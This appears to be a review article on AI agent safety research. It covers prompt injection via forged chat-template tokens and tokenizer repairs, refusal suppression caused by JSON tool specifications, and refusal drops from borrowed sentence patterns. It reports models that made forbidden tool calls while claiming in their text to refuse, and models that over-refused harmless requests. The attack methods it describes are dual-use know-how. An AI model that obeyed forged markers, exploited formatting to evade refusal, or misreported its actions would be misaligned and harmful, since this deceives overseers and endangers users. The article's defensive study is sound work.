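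Chat training is the obvious place for a model to learn this. The researchers compared three models with their base versions, which had not had that training. Base models don't know when to end a turn, so their replies are hard to score as tool calls. Instead, the comparison used the raw scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens:

margin = score of the attacker's tool − score of the user's tool

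The identity gap is then the margin in Matched minus the margin in Split. An increase of *d* in the margin multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's tool by *e*^*d*.

| Model | Gap before chat training | Gap after chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

For Qwen3-8B, the reserved tokens multiplied the attacker's odds by about 0.6 before chat training and by about 2 afterwards. All three models moved in the same direction, and the effect of adding tokens alone didn't change. There are only three pairs and the sizes vary enormously, but the result fits Zhan and colleagues' proposed explanation that the model learns to treat the reserved token as genuine because in training it always comes at a real boundary.

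### Longer tasks and other channels

InjecAgent examines only the model's next reply. AgentDojo lets an agent finish a whole task, in settings such as banking and travel, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the injected instruction. Across 409 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, the identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

These gaps are smaller partly because the attack succeeds less often in complete tasks. On a second set of tasks, Llama-3.1 carried out the injected instruction in 19.1% of banking cases in Matched and 6.7% in Split, so removing the reserved tokens prevented about two thirds of the successes. Qwen3-8B's rate on travel tasks fell from 30.2% to 4.7%. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and setting in that set, but only six were statistically significant in every run.

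Another experiment from the same month seems at first to contradict this. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested five models with the injected instruction in the user's message instead of a tool result. On average, the look of a forged user turn added 30.4 points to the attack's success, and the reserved tokens added only 7.1. Llama-3.1-8B, which had a gap of 58 points in the InjecAgent test, had almost none here until the researchers added a warning to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

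| Llama-3.1-8B | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message gives the task only | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| System message adds the warning | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |

A model already follows a user's instructions, so with no warning the ordinary text succeeded nearly every time and the reserved tokens made no difference. The warning almost stopped the plain instruction from working but hardly affected the forged turn with reserved tokens. The effect varied greatly between models, and the same warning stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B but almost none on GPT-OSS-20B. Still, a developer who has written a careful system message probably has more to gain from fixing the tokenizer than one who has taken no other precautions.

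Text can also gain authority without any markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal state which role it assigned to each token. The training texts were identical except for their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers applied the user label to text written in the style of a model's private reasoning, the classifiers still rated it as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, which means the style outweighed the genuine marker. Qwen3-8B's response to split markers looks like a related weakness, and no change to the tokenizer will fix it.

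### Encoding special tokens as plain text

Model developers have several ways to keep forged markers from becoming reserved tokens. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes a format in which the application inserts the markers by number and encodes the messages separately, and cites resistance to prompt injection as one reason. For existing models, the standard repair is the `split_special_tokens` option in Hugging Face's widely used software library. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a tokenizer normally keeps special tokens whole. With the option on, it splits them, so a three-character marker for the start of a text becomes three ordinary tokens. The option is off by default.

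Turning this option on puts the server in the Split condition, but only for tokens that the model's configuration lists as special. Many configurations include tool-protocol tokens, such as the markers around tool calls and tool results, without that label. The option leaves these tokens whole and gives no error message, so a developer who tests it on the main conversation markers will see it work and may assume that it covers the rest.

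Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations between them. In 33 of those configurations, covering 255 models (64%), the option left intact at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could forge. In a separate audit of 256 tokenizers, Yang and colleagues found that all of them turned forged markers into reserved tokens by default, and 56.6% still did so for at least one marker with the option on. That share was 84.7% for Qwen models, 72.2% for DeepSeek models, and zero for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two audits chose their models by different rules, so their overall rates of 64% and 57% are about as close as could be expected.

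The uncovered tokens do carry some authority. Forged tool results built only from them gave identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that had such tokens. Their success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of forged system messages. However, an agent takes in far more untrusted text through its tools than a chatbot does, and the standard option leaves this channel open.

Both teams built a fuller repair on the same principle, which is to encode text according to where it came from:

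1. Encode the parts of the prompt that the application wrote in the usual way, so that real markers become reserved tokens.
2. Encode text from users, documents and tools with a second copy of the tokenizer that has no rule for recognising marker strings.
3. Join the resulting tokens and send those to the model. Joining the text first and encoding it afterwards would turn the forged markers back into reserved tokens.

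Some developers might try to skip the recognition step by calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly. Zhan and colleagues found that this also skips the steps that prepare the text. The direct call handles plain test strings correctly, but it drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A few models, including Kimi-K2, need a further change because their reserved tokens are part of the basic vocabulary.

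The repair changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Deleting the marker strings before encoding also keeps them from becoming reserved tokens, but it damages text that legitimately contains them, such as a log that a programmer pastes in to ask why a conversation was cut short. Yang and colleagues asked models 200 questions about text that contained markers. The models answered 8.5% correctly with normal encoding, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers, and 59.9% with the researchers' version of the repair. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 89% throughout.

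The repair doesn't weaken every attack. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the average success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0% after the repair when the system message contained no warning. The forged text no longer ends the user's turn, so the instruction stays inside a message that the model tends to obey. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to the repair can also recover much of the lost success.

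Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with ASIDE, which goes further than the tokenizer repair by giving instructions and data different internal representations. With normal encoding, four types of attack succeeded against it 0% to 0.3% of the time, but its accuracy on harmless tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the version without that training. A developer can add the tokenizer repair to an existing model without retraining it or accepting that loss.

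Forged markers can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to give the model instructions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM in which a message containing the text of an image placeholder but no image could crash the program. The flaw came from the same mistake of treating characters in a message as a command about the prompt's structure.

### What logs and moderation filters receive

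Suppose the town's developer suspects that a web page misled the assistant and checks the log. If the log stores prompts as text, a forged marker looks the same whether the tokenizer turned it into a reserved token or six subwords. The developer can't tell which one the model received, or whether a fix to the tokenizer was working at the time. On Llama-3.1, forged markers succeeded in nearly every test case as reserved tokens and in about two fifths of cases as subwords.

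A keyword filter can't tell the two versions apart either, because it receives identical characters in both cases. The developer could add the marker strings to the filter's list, but it would then block both versions, along with any harmless page that explains how chat templates work. A toxicity classifier would give both versions the same score.

A guard model has its own tokenizer, so a string that is a reserved token for the chat model may be ordinary text to the guard. The guard can still classify the injected instruction by its meaning and perhaps catch it, but its output can't show how the chat model's tokenizer encoded the string. If the guard is from the same family as the chat model and uses the same markers, a forged marker might also become a reserved token in the guard's prompt, so the repair has to be applied to the guard as well.

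Zhan and colleagues recommend that researchers who study these attacks report the token numbers along with the text. Recording token numbers would also help anyone running an agent. Yang and colleagues define a safe encoder as one that can never produce any of the template's reserved tokens from untrusted text. A server that tracks where each tool result starts and ends can test for this by looking for reserved token numbers in between. If it finds one, the encoder has let a forged marker through. This test doesn't require interpreting the page's text.

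## Tool descriptions written in JSON

An agent can use a tool only if its prompt describes it. For each tool, the developer writes a specification containing a name, a sentence on what the tool does and a list of arguments, and sends it with every request. The specification is normally in JSON because the software that runs the tool expects calls in an equally strict format. The layout of this text seems to make some models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though it contains no forged markers or hidden instructions.

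In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt was longer than the chatbot's and added a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and the tool specifications. Any of these differences could have caused the drop.

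### Scoring refusal from the model's activations

To compare the possible causes, Pan and colleagues needed harmful and harmless requests that differed in little else. They took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a collection of tool-use scenarios, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each as a harmless request with the same setting, task structure and tools. For example, a request to read a stranger's messages might become a request to read one's own. The researchers checked every rewrite by hand. They used 280 of the pairs to build a measure of refusal and the other 120 to test it.

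The measure builds on work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer, Arditi and colleagues averaged a token's row of numbers over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted:

*r* = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding *r*, called the refusal direction, to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga and gave the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

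Pan and colleagues used this direction to give each new prompt a refusal score:

*s* = (*h* · *r*) / |*r*|

Here *h* is the row of numbers for the prompt's last token, just before the reply begins. The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *r* and adding the results, and |*r*| is the length of *r*. A higher score means a stronger refusal signal. With two numbers instead of thousands, *r* might be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt with *h* = (2, 1) would then score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one with *h* = (1, −2) would score (3 − 8) / 5 = −1.

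AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Llama's AUROC was 0.927 on chatbot prompts and fell to 0.740 on agent prompts with the same direction. With a new direction calculated from the agent prompts, it was 0.834. So about half of the fall came from using a direction that fitted the agent prompts poorly, and the rest from a loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests.

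AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it would not change if the agent prompt lowered every score by the same amount, even if the model then refused less often. AUROC helps locate a cause, but it can't replace counting refusals.

### Role, instructions, specifications and length

Pan and colleagues added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time and scored each version with the chatbot's refusal direction. They also padded the chatbot prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the full agent prompt.

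| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With the role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With the tool-use instructions as well | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With the tool specifications as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chatbot, padded to the agent's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The role description made almost no difference. The tool-use instructions lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, and the specifications lowered it by a further 0.07 to 0.15. The average further fall was 0.099, nearly three times the effect of the instructions. Pan and colleagues give an average of 0.136 for the specifications, but they measure from the plain chatbot prompt, so their figure includes the effect of the other parts.

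Length explains only a little of this, although padding alone lowered Qwen's score by 0.034. Much longer prompts can have larger effects. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of random padding to agent tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's, which started at about 80%, fell. The padded chatbot prompt therefore rules out length as the main cause for prompts of the size that Pan and colleagues used, but not for an agent whose context has grown much longer from reading documents.

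### One weather tool, two layouts

A tool specification contains information, such as what the tool does, and a layout that organises it. Pan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather tool. A slightly fuller version of their example looks like this in JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
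      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City to look up"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "description": "Celsius or Fahrenheit"}
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The flattened version is plain text:

```
get_weather(city, unit)
- Look up the weather in a city.
- city: city to look up
- unit: Celsius or Fahrenheit
```

A person could work out what the tool does from either version. Flattening removes the brackets, the nesting and standard field names such as "parameters". It also drops the data types and the note that the city is required, so the flattened version contains slightly less information.

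To test meaning separately, the researchers kept the JSON and replaced the words in the tool's name, arguments and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length. The first row below repeats the result for the prompt with no specifications.

| Tool specifications | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
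| Flattened text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Flattening the JSON specifications recovered almost all of the loss they caused in Llama, about three quarters of it in Qwen, and slightly more than all of it in Mistral. Nonsense words helped Llama and Mistral a little and made Qwen slightly worse. Such words don't indicate what a tool is for, so the loss can't be due to a tempting or dangerous tool and is better explained by the layout.

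Some of the recovery might still be an artifact of the test. The refusal direction came from chatbot prompts, and flattened text looks more like ordinary chat than JSON does, so the direction may fit flattened text better. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the layout matters. It could be the nesting, the field names or perhaps the tool-protocol tokens that some chat templates place around specifications.

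Pan and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. When developers train a model to use tools, they repeatedly give it JSON specifications in examples where the right response is to call a tool. The layout may therefore become a cue to act. They did not test this, but an experiment on a different format is consistent with their explanation.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They selected questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when the answer choices were absent. With the choices present, the probability that its reply would begin with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals, was about 0.5. Adding the usual instruction to answer with a single letter lowered this to about 0.05. A sentence that only introduced the task as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34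 and 0.52.

The main harm here is to measurement, because an evaluator could mistake a knowledge score for evidence about refusal. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, likewise found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on otherwise identical items. But the two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap is partly due to the scoring.

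### The Schema Direction

Pan and colleagues then looked at how the JSON layout changes a model's activations. They ran each request with JSON specifications and again with flattened ones, subtracted the second row of numbers from the first, and averaged the differences:

Schema Direction = average of (*h* with JSON − *h* with flattened text)

They calculated it separately for harmful and harmless requests, then compared it with Llama's refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For harmful requests the similarity was negative at every layer, so switching to JSON moved the activations away from refusal. For harmless requests it was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones. The format still had an effect at the first generated token, where harmful requests had clearly higher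 refusal scores than harmless ones with flattened specifications, but the scores were much closer with JSON.

So far this is only a correlation, because the JSON layout could move the activations in this direction but reduce refusals by some other route. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used steering, changing the model's activations while it runs. They kept the JSON prompt and subtracted the harmful-request Schema Direction, scaled by a number α, from Llama's activations at one layer, at every step of the reply.

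| Llama's response | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Made a harmful tool call | 95.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Produced unusable output | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% |

The prompts were identical at every setting, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. At α = 4, proper refusals replaced most of the harmful calls that disappeared, which is good evidence that activations along the Schema Direction can affect whether Llama acts or refuses. At higher settings, the model mostly broke down.

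The test doesn't establish that the effect is specific to this direction, because it didn't include a comparison with a random direction of the same size. Epifantsev and colleagues did include a random control. Switching off the ten parts of Llama that most favoured answer letters raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random parts of the same layers changed little. The rise was small and didn't occur in Qwen3-8B.

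Pan and colleagues also applied steering only to harmful requests, so at α = 4 the model might have refused many harmless ones too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They extracted directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, so it is a simplification to speak of a single refusal direction, but steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

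### How much a weaker refusal signal explains

If JSON specifications caused unsafe tool calls only by weakening the refusal signal, restoring the signal should prevent those calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using matching chat and tool-use requests on five models, including the same Mistral model. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available.

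The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. The exception, Llama-3.1-70B, still made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. The researchers then set the signal in each tool prompt back to its value in the matching chat prompt:

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Of these, by making a safe call instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3 points |
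| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9 points |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3 points |

In every model but Gemma, most unsafe calls went ahead. Where the repair worked, it mostly stopped the model from calling any tool, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The refusal signal evidently influences whether a model calls a tool but has little effect on how safe the call is.

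These results make it unlikely that a single direction accounts for the whole fall in refusals. They don't directly contradict Pan and colleagues, because the tool prompts also differed from the chat prompts in wording, and nobody flattened the specifications.

The effect is smaller in larger and newer models, and may have a different cause. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. Tools such as zooming raised the rate at which the models failed to refuse harmful requests by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rise was 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. In five proprietary models, switching between a minimal and a more structured prompt changed this rate by at most half a point.

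Takehi and colleagues propose that tool results bury the original request. Failures became more common as a model made more calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is going to refuse would probably make few calls anyway. Their better evidence is that repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures. Buried requests can't explain the loss in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which measured the signal before the model had made any calls. Both problems could occur in the same agent.

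### Judging in plain text, acting in JSON

Flattening the specifications everywhere would be awkward, because the agent's software depends on the structured format. SafeKeep, the safeguard that Pan and colleagues built, uses each layout for a different job:

1. The application sends the same model a separate question. The prompt contains the agent's role and instructions, flattened tool specifications and the request, and asks whether carrying out the request would be unsafe.
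2. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still has its JSON specifications.
3. If the answer is yes, the application blocks all tool calls and writes the first words of a refusal, which the model completes.

This needs no retraining and no access to activations, so a developer can use it with a hosted model. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes a similar fix for a different problem. Asking for structured output made most of the open-weight models it covers less accurate, and letting the model reason freely before producing that output recovered most of the lost accuracy.

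The researchers tested SafeKeep on *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of explicitly malicious tasks and harmless counterparts on the same topics. One harmless task is to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport. The tools are simulated, so calling them has no real-world effect. As a control, the researchers tested SafeJudge, a version that used the same safety question but kept the specifications in JSON.

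| Harmful requests refused | No safeguard | SafeJudge (JSON) | SafeKeep (flattened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% |

For Llama, asking the safety question had almost no effect when the tool specifications were in JSON, but flattening the specifications raised refusals by 66 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that layout affects what a model does as well as its internal scores. The effect was much smaller for Gemini, and GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests with flattened text. The average gain over SafeJudge comes mostly from the two small open models.

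The rate of false refusals can be calculated from the published results, which don't list it. Half of the 352 test requests were harmful, so overall accuracy is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the share of harmless requests the agent handled correctly. Llama with SafeKeep refused 72.2% of harmful requests and had an overall accuracy of 79.3%, so it handled 2 × 79.3 − 72.2 = 86.4% of harmless requests correctly and about 14% wrongly.

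| Harmless requests handled wrongly | No safeguard | SafeJudge (JSON) | SafeKeep (flattened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6% | 43% | 13% |
| Average | 2% | 15% | 11% |

Most of the added errors are probably refusals. The table also shows why GPT-5.4 mini had the odd result: its JSON judge refused more harmful requests because it objected to many requests overall, including over two fifths of the harmless ones. The JSON layout made Llama approve nearly everything and GPT-5.4 mini object to far too many requests, which suggests that it damages judgement generally and doesn't always push towards compliance.

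An error rate of 11% could be a serious problem in daily use. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the average rates, SafeKeep would raise the number of harmful requests refused from about 2 to 7, and the number of harmless requests mishandled from about 200 to 1,100. Ordinary requests should cause fewer errors than AgentHarm's harmless requests, which were written to resemble harmful ones, but a developer would need to measure this on real traffic.

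SafeKeep also cut the average success rate of prompt injection attacks on the InjecAgent cases from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4 mini contributed nothing to this fall, since no attack had succeeded against it even without a safeguard. The figures don't measure whether users got what they asked for. The ideal response to an injected instruction is to ignore it and finish the user's task, but SafeKeep stops and refuses. A resident who asks the town's assistant for opening hours might get a refusal because somebody has tampered with the web page.

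Pan and colleagues report no figures for time or cost. Each check adds a model call that outputs only one word but must process the instructions and every tool description again. Injected instructions arrive in tool results, so catching them requires another check after the tool runs. An agent that makes ten tool calls might need ten or more checks. SafeKeep still missed nearly 30% of the harmful AgentHarm requests.

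### The request stays visible to filters

Nothing about the JSON layout hides the harmful request from a keyword filter or toxicity classifier, which receives the same user message in both settings. What fails is the model's own refusal. (The wording of a request affects refusals in agents too, but here the wording was fixed.)

Cleaning the input doesn't help, because the trigger is text that the developer wrote and the agent needs. A separate guard model is more useful here than against forged markers, since the harmful meaning is visible. It may be safest to give the guard the request alone or with flattened specifications, because Llama's performance as a judge (6.2% with JSON and 72.2% without) suggests that a guard built on a similar model could have the same weakness.

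Checks on the model's output have to cover tool calls as well as text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their written reply. This happened 219 times even when the system message told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and a filter that read only the replies would have recorded each case as a refusal.

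## Sentence patterns learned from training data

Pan and colleagues suspected that a JSON layout becomes a cue to act because training so often pairs it with tool calls. Sentence structure could become a cue in the same way. If most questions about countries in a training set share one structure, a model can learn to recognise it and reply with a country, whatever the words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens and whether it affects refusals. The paper gives good evidence that a model can learn such a link, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o has learned one. Its refusal results are more mixed than most accounts suggest.

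### Templates and subject areas

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a collection of text. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but is meaningless, yet in the study's main example a trained model answers "France" to both. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that models learn templates from their training data and repeat them in the text they generate.

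A correlation is spurious when it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an answer right. Shaib and colleagues count a template as spuriously predictive of a subject area when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

Suppose 3% of the questions in a training set are about countries. If 40% of those questions and 2% of all questions have the Paris template, then 0.4 × 0.03 / 0.02 = 60% of the questions with that template are about countries. A model that guessed "country" from the grammar alone would usually be right, but it would be wrong when somebody used the same grammar to ask about food.

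The Paris example can't establish this by itself, because "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that a model might answer "France" to almost any short question with "Paris" in it. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers needed to know which templates a model had seen with which subjects.

### Five versions of a sentence

They built a training set from TRex, a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact links two names, such as a place and its country or a person and an occupation. Every kind of fact got a single template of its own, and the sentences were as neutral as possible, so none of them used a phrase like "is located in". The set had 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and then tested five versions of each sentence. For countries, the versions were:

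| Version | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y | Words, meaning and template |
| Synonym | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to Y | Meaning and template |
| Antonym | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y | Template |
| Disfluent | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under Y | Template |
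| Paraphrase | (One would be correct to state that) a fundamental association exists between X and Y | Meaning |

The model receives everything up to Y and has to supply Y. In the in-domain test, each pair of names appears in the template that training used for that kind of fact. The cross-domain test keeps the same correct answer but uses a template from a different kind of fact, so a place and its country might appear in a sentence pattern that the model has seen only with genres.

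Different habits should produce different patterns of success:

| What the model relies on | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the sentence | Right on exact, synonym and paraphrase | The same |
| Memorised pairs of names | Right on all five | Right on all five |
| Words linked to a subject area | Right on exact and synonym | Wrong |
| Grammar linked to a subject area | Right on antonym and disfluent as well | Wrong |

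Shaib and colleagues also combine the versions in one formula:

*R*(*d*) = average of [*M*(*e* | *p*⁻) + *M*(*e* | *p*⁺)]

Here *M*(*e* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives the correct name *e* after prompt *p*. The prompt *p*⁺ keeps the meaning, *p*⁻ breaks it, and *d* is the subject area. A model that relied on meaning would score about 1 both in-domain and cross-domain, because it would do well on *p*⁺ and badly on *p*⁻. A model that had memorised the pairs would score close to 2 in both tests. A model that relied on grammar would score close to 2 in-domain and far lower cross-domain, so the drop between the tests matters more than the score in either one.

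### What OLMo-2 learned

These are the results for the chat-trained versions of OLMo-2, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
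| 13B, in-domain | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

Moving a pair of names into another subject's template lowered scores by 37 to 54 points on the first three versions. For the base models, which had no chat training, the drop was 45 to 57 points. Larger models were better at handling paraphrases within the same subject, but neither size nor chat training eliminated the drop when the template came from a different subject.

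Some of the wrong answers were the kind that the prompt's sentence pattern had called for in training. One cross-domain prompt put Catalonia into a pattern that the training data had used to say what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain".

That answer is defensible, though, and it points to a weakness in the design. A sentence that asks only for something associated with Catalonia doesn't specify which fact to give. The researchers removed every other clue to the subject, so the sentence pattern became one of the few signs of what to answer, and learning it was a reasonable response to this training set. The experiment shows that models readily learn a link between grammar and subject when they have few other clues. In ordinary training data the words usually identify the subject too, so the link may be weaker.

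The nonsense sentences don't fit the grammar explanation well either. A model that relied on parts of speech should succeed on disfluent sentences in-domain, but the chat-trained models managed only 13% to 24%, slightly below their cross-domain scores. Only the antonym column matches the predicted pattern. The example sentences suggest a reason. The antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may have linked each subject to a frame of common small words, and not to a sequence of parts of speech. (The antonym example also contains a double negative, since to lack a detachment is to be attached, so its meaning hasn't really been reversed. Some of the other antonym sentences do reverse it.)

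"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore an unusual case. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, written for MIT News, Zewe says that models in these tests often answered even complete nonsense correctly. But none of the six OLMo-2 models did so more than 28% of the time.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides some independent support for the broader finding. During fine-tuning, it tied question templates to an attribute such as a person's profession. The stronger the link, the less accurately the model answered questions about people it already knew.

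### GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same habit in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. Each task has its own set of prompt templates, which makes it a subject area for this purpose. One task, Sentiment140, asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. The first figure in each cell is in-domain and the second is cross-domain:

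| Sentiment140, % correct | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |

On a second task, E-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's scores changed by at most 4 points between the two tests. The researchers take this small change as a sign that the model had memorised answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost 10 to 31 points on every version.

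OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on both tasks. OpenAI and Meta haven't disclosed enough about their training data to show whether GPT-4o or Llama 4 did, so Shaib and colleagues call the results for those two models speculative.

The way they sorted the templates is a more serious problem. Without the training data, they relied on the model's own success. If a model answered an item correctly with a template's exact wording, the template counted as in-domain for that item, and if not, it counted as cross-domain. They excluded items that the model got right with every template. This rule almost guarantees a gap, because some instructions are clearer than others, and a clear instruction will probably still work better than a confusing one after both are reworded with synonyms. So a fall from 69% to 36% shows that GPT-4o is sensitive to wording, but not that it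 has linked grammar to a subject.

Two smaller points add to the doubt. Even when the instruction is nonsense, the prompt still contains the tweet and the three possible labels, so a reader could guess the task. Llama 4's Sentiment140 scores are also all close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they come from very few items.

### Refusals with borrowed patterns

By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to refuse mainly in text with certain sentence patterns might refuse less often when a request comes with a pattern from data that contains no refusals. In the refusal study, Shaib and colleagues added a pattern before or after each of 1,000 harmful requests. The patterns came from mathematics data and from chain-of-thought data, in which models write out their reasoning. The researchers tested all five versions of each pattern on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which refused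 40% of the requests with nothing added.

| Refusal rate | Chain-of-thought, before | Chain-of-thought, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Average | 22.8% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 62.0% |

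The fall from 40% to 2.5% is very large. Nine of the ten chain-of-thought conditions lowered refusals, but eight of the ten mathematics conditions raised them, in one case to 78.5%. The mathematics data presumably contain few refusals as well, so if the explanation were right, refusals should have fallen there too.

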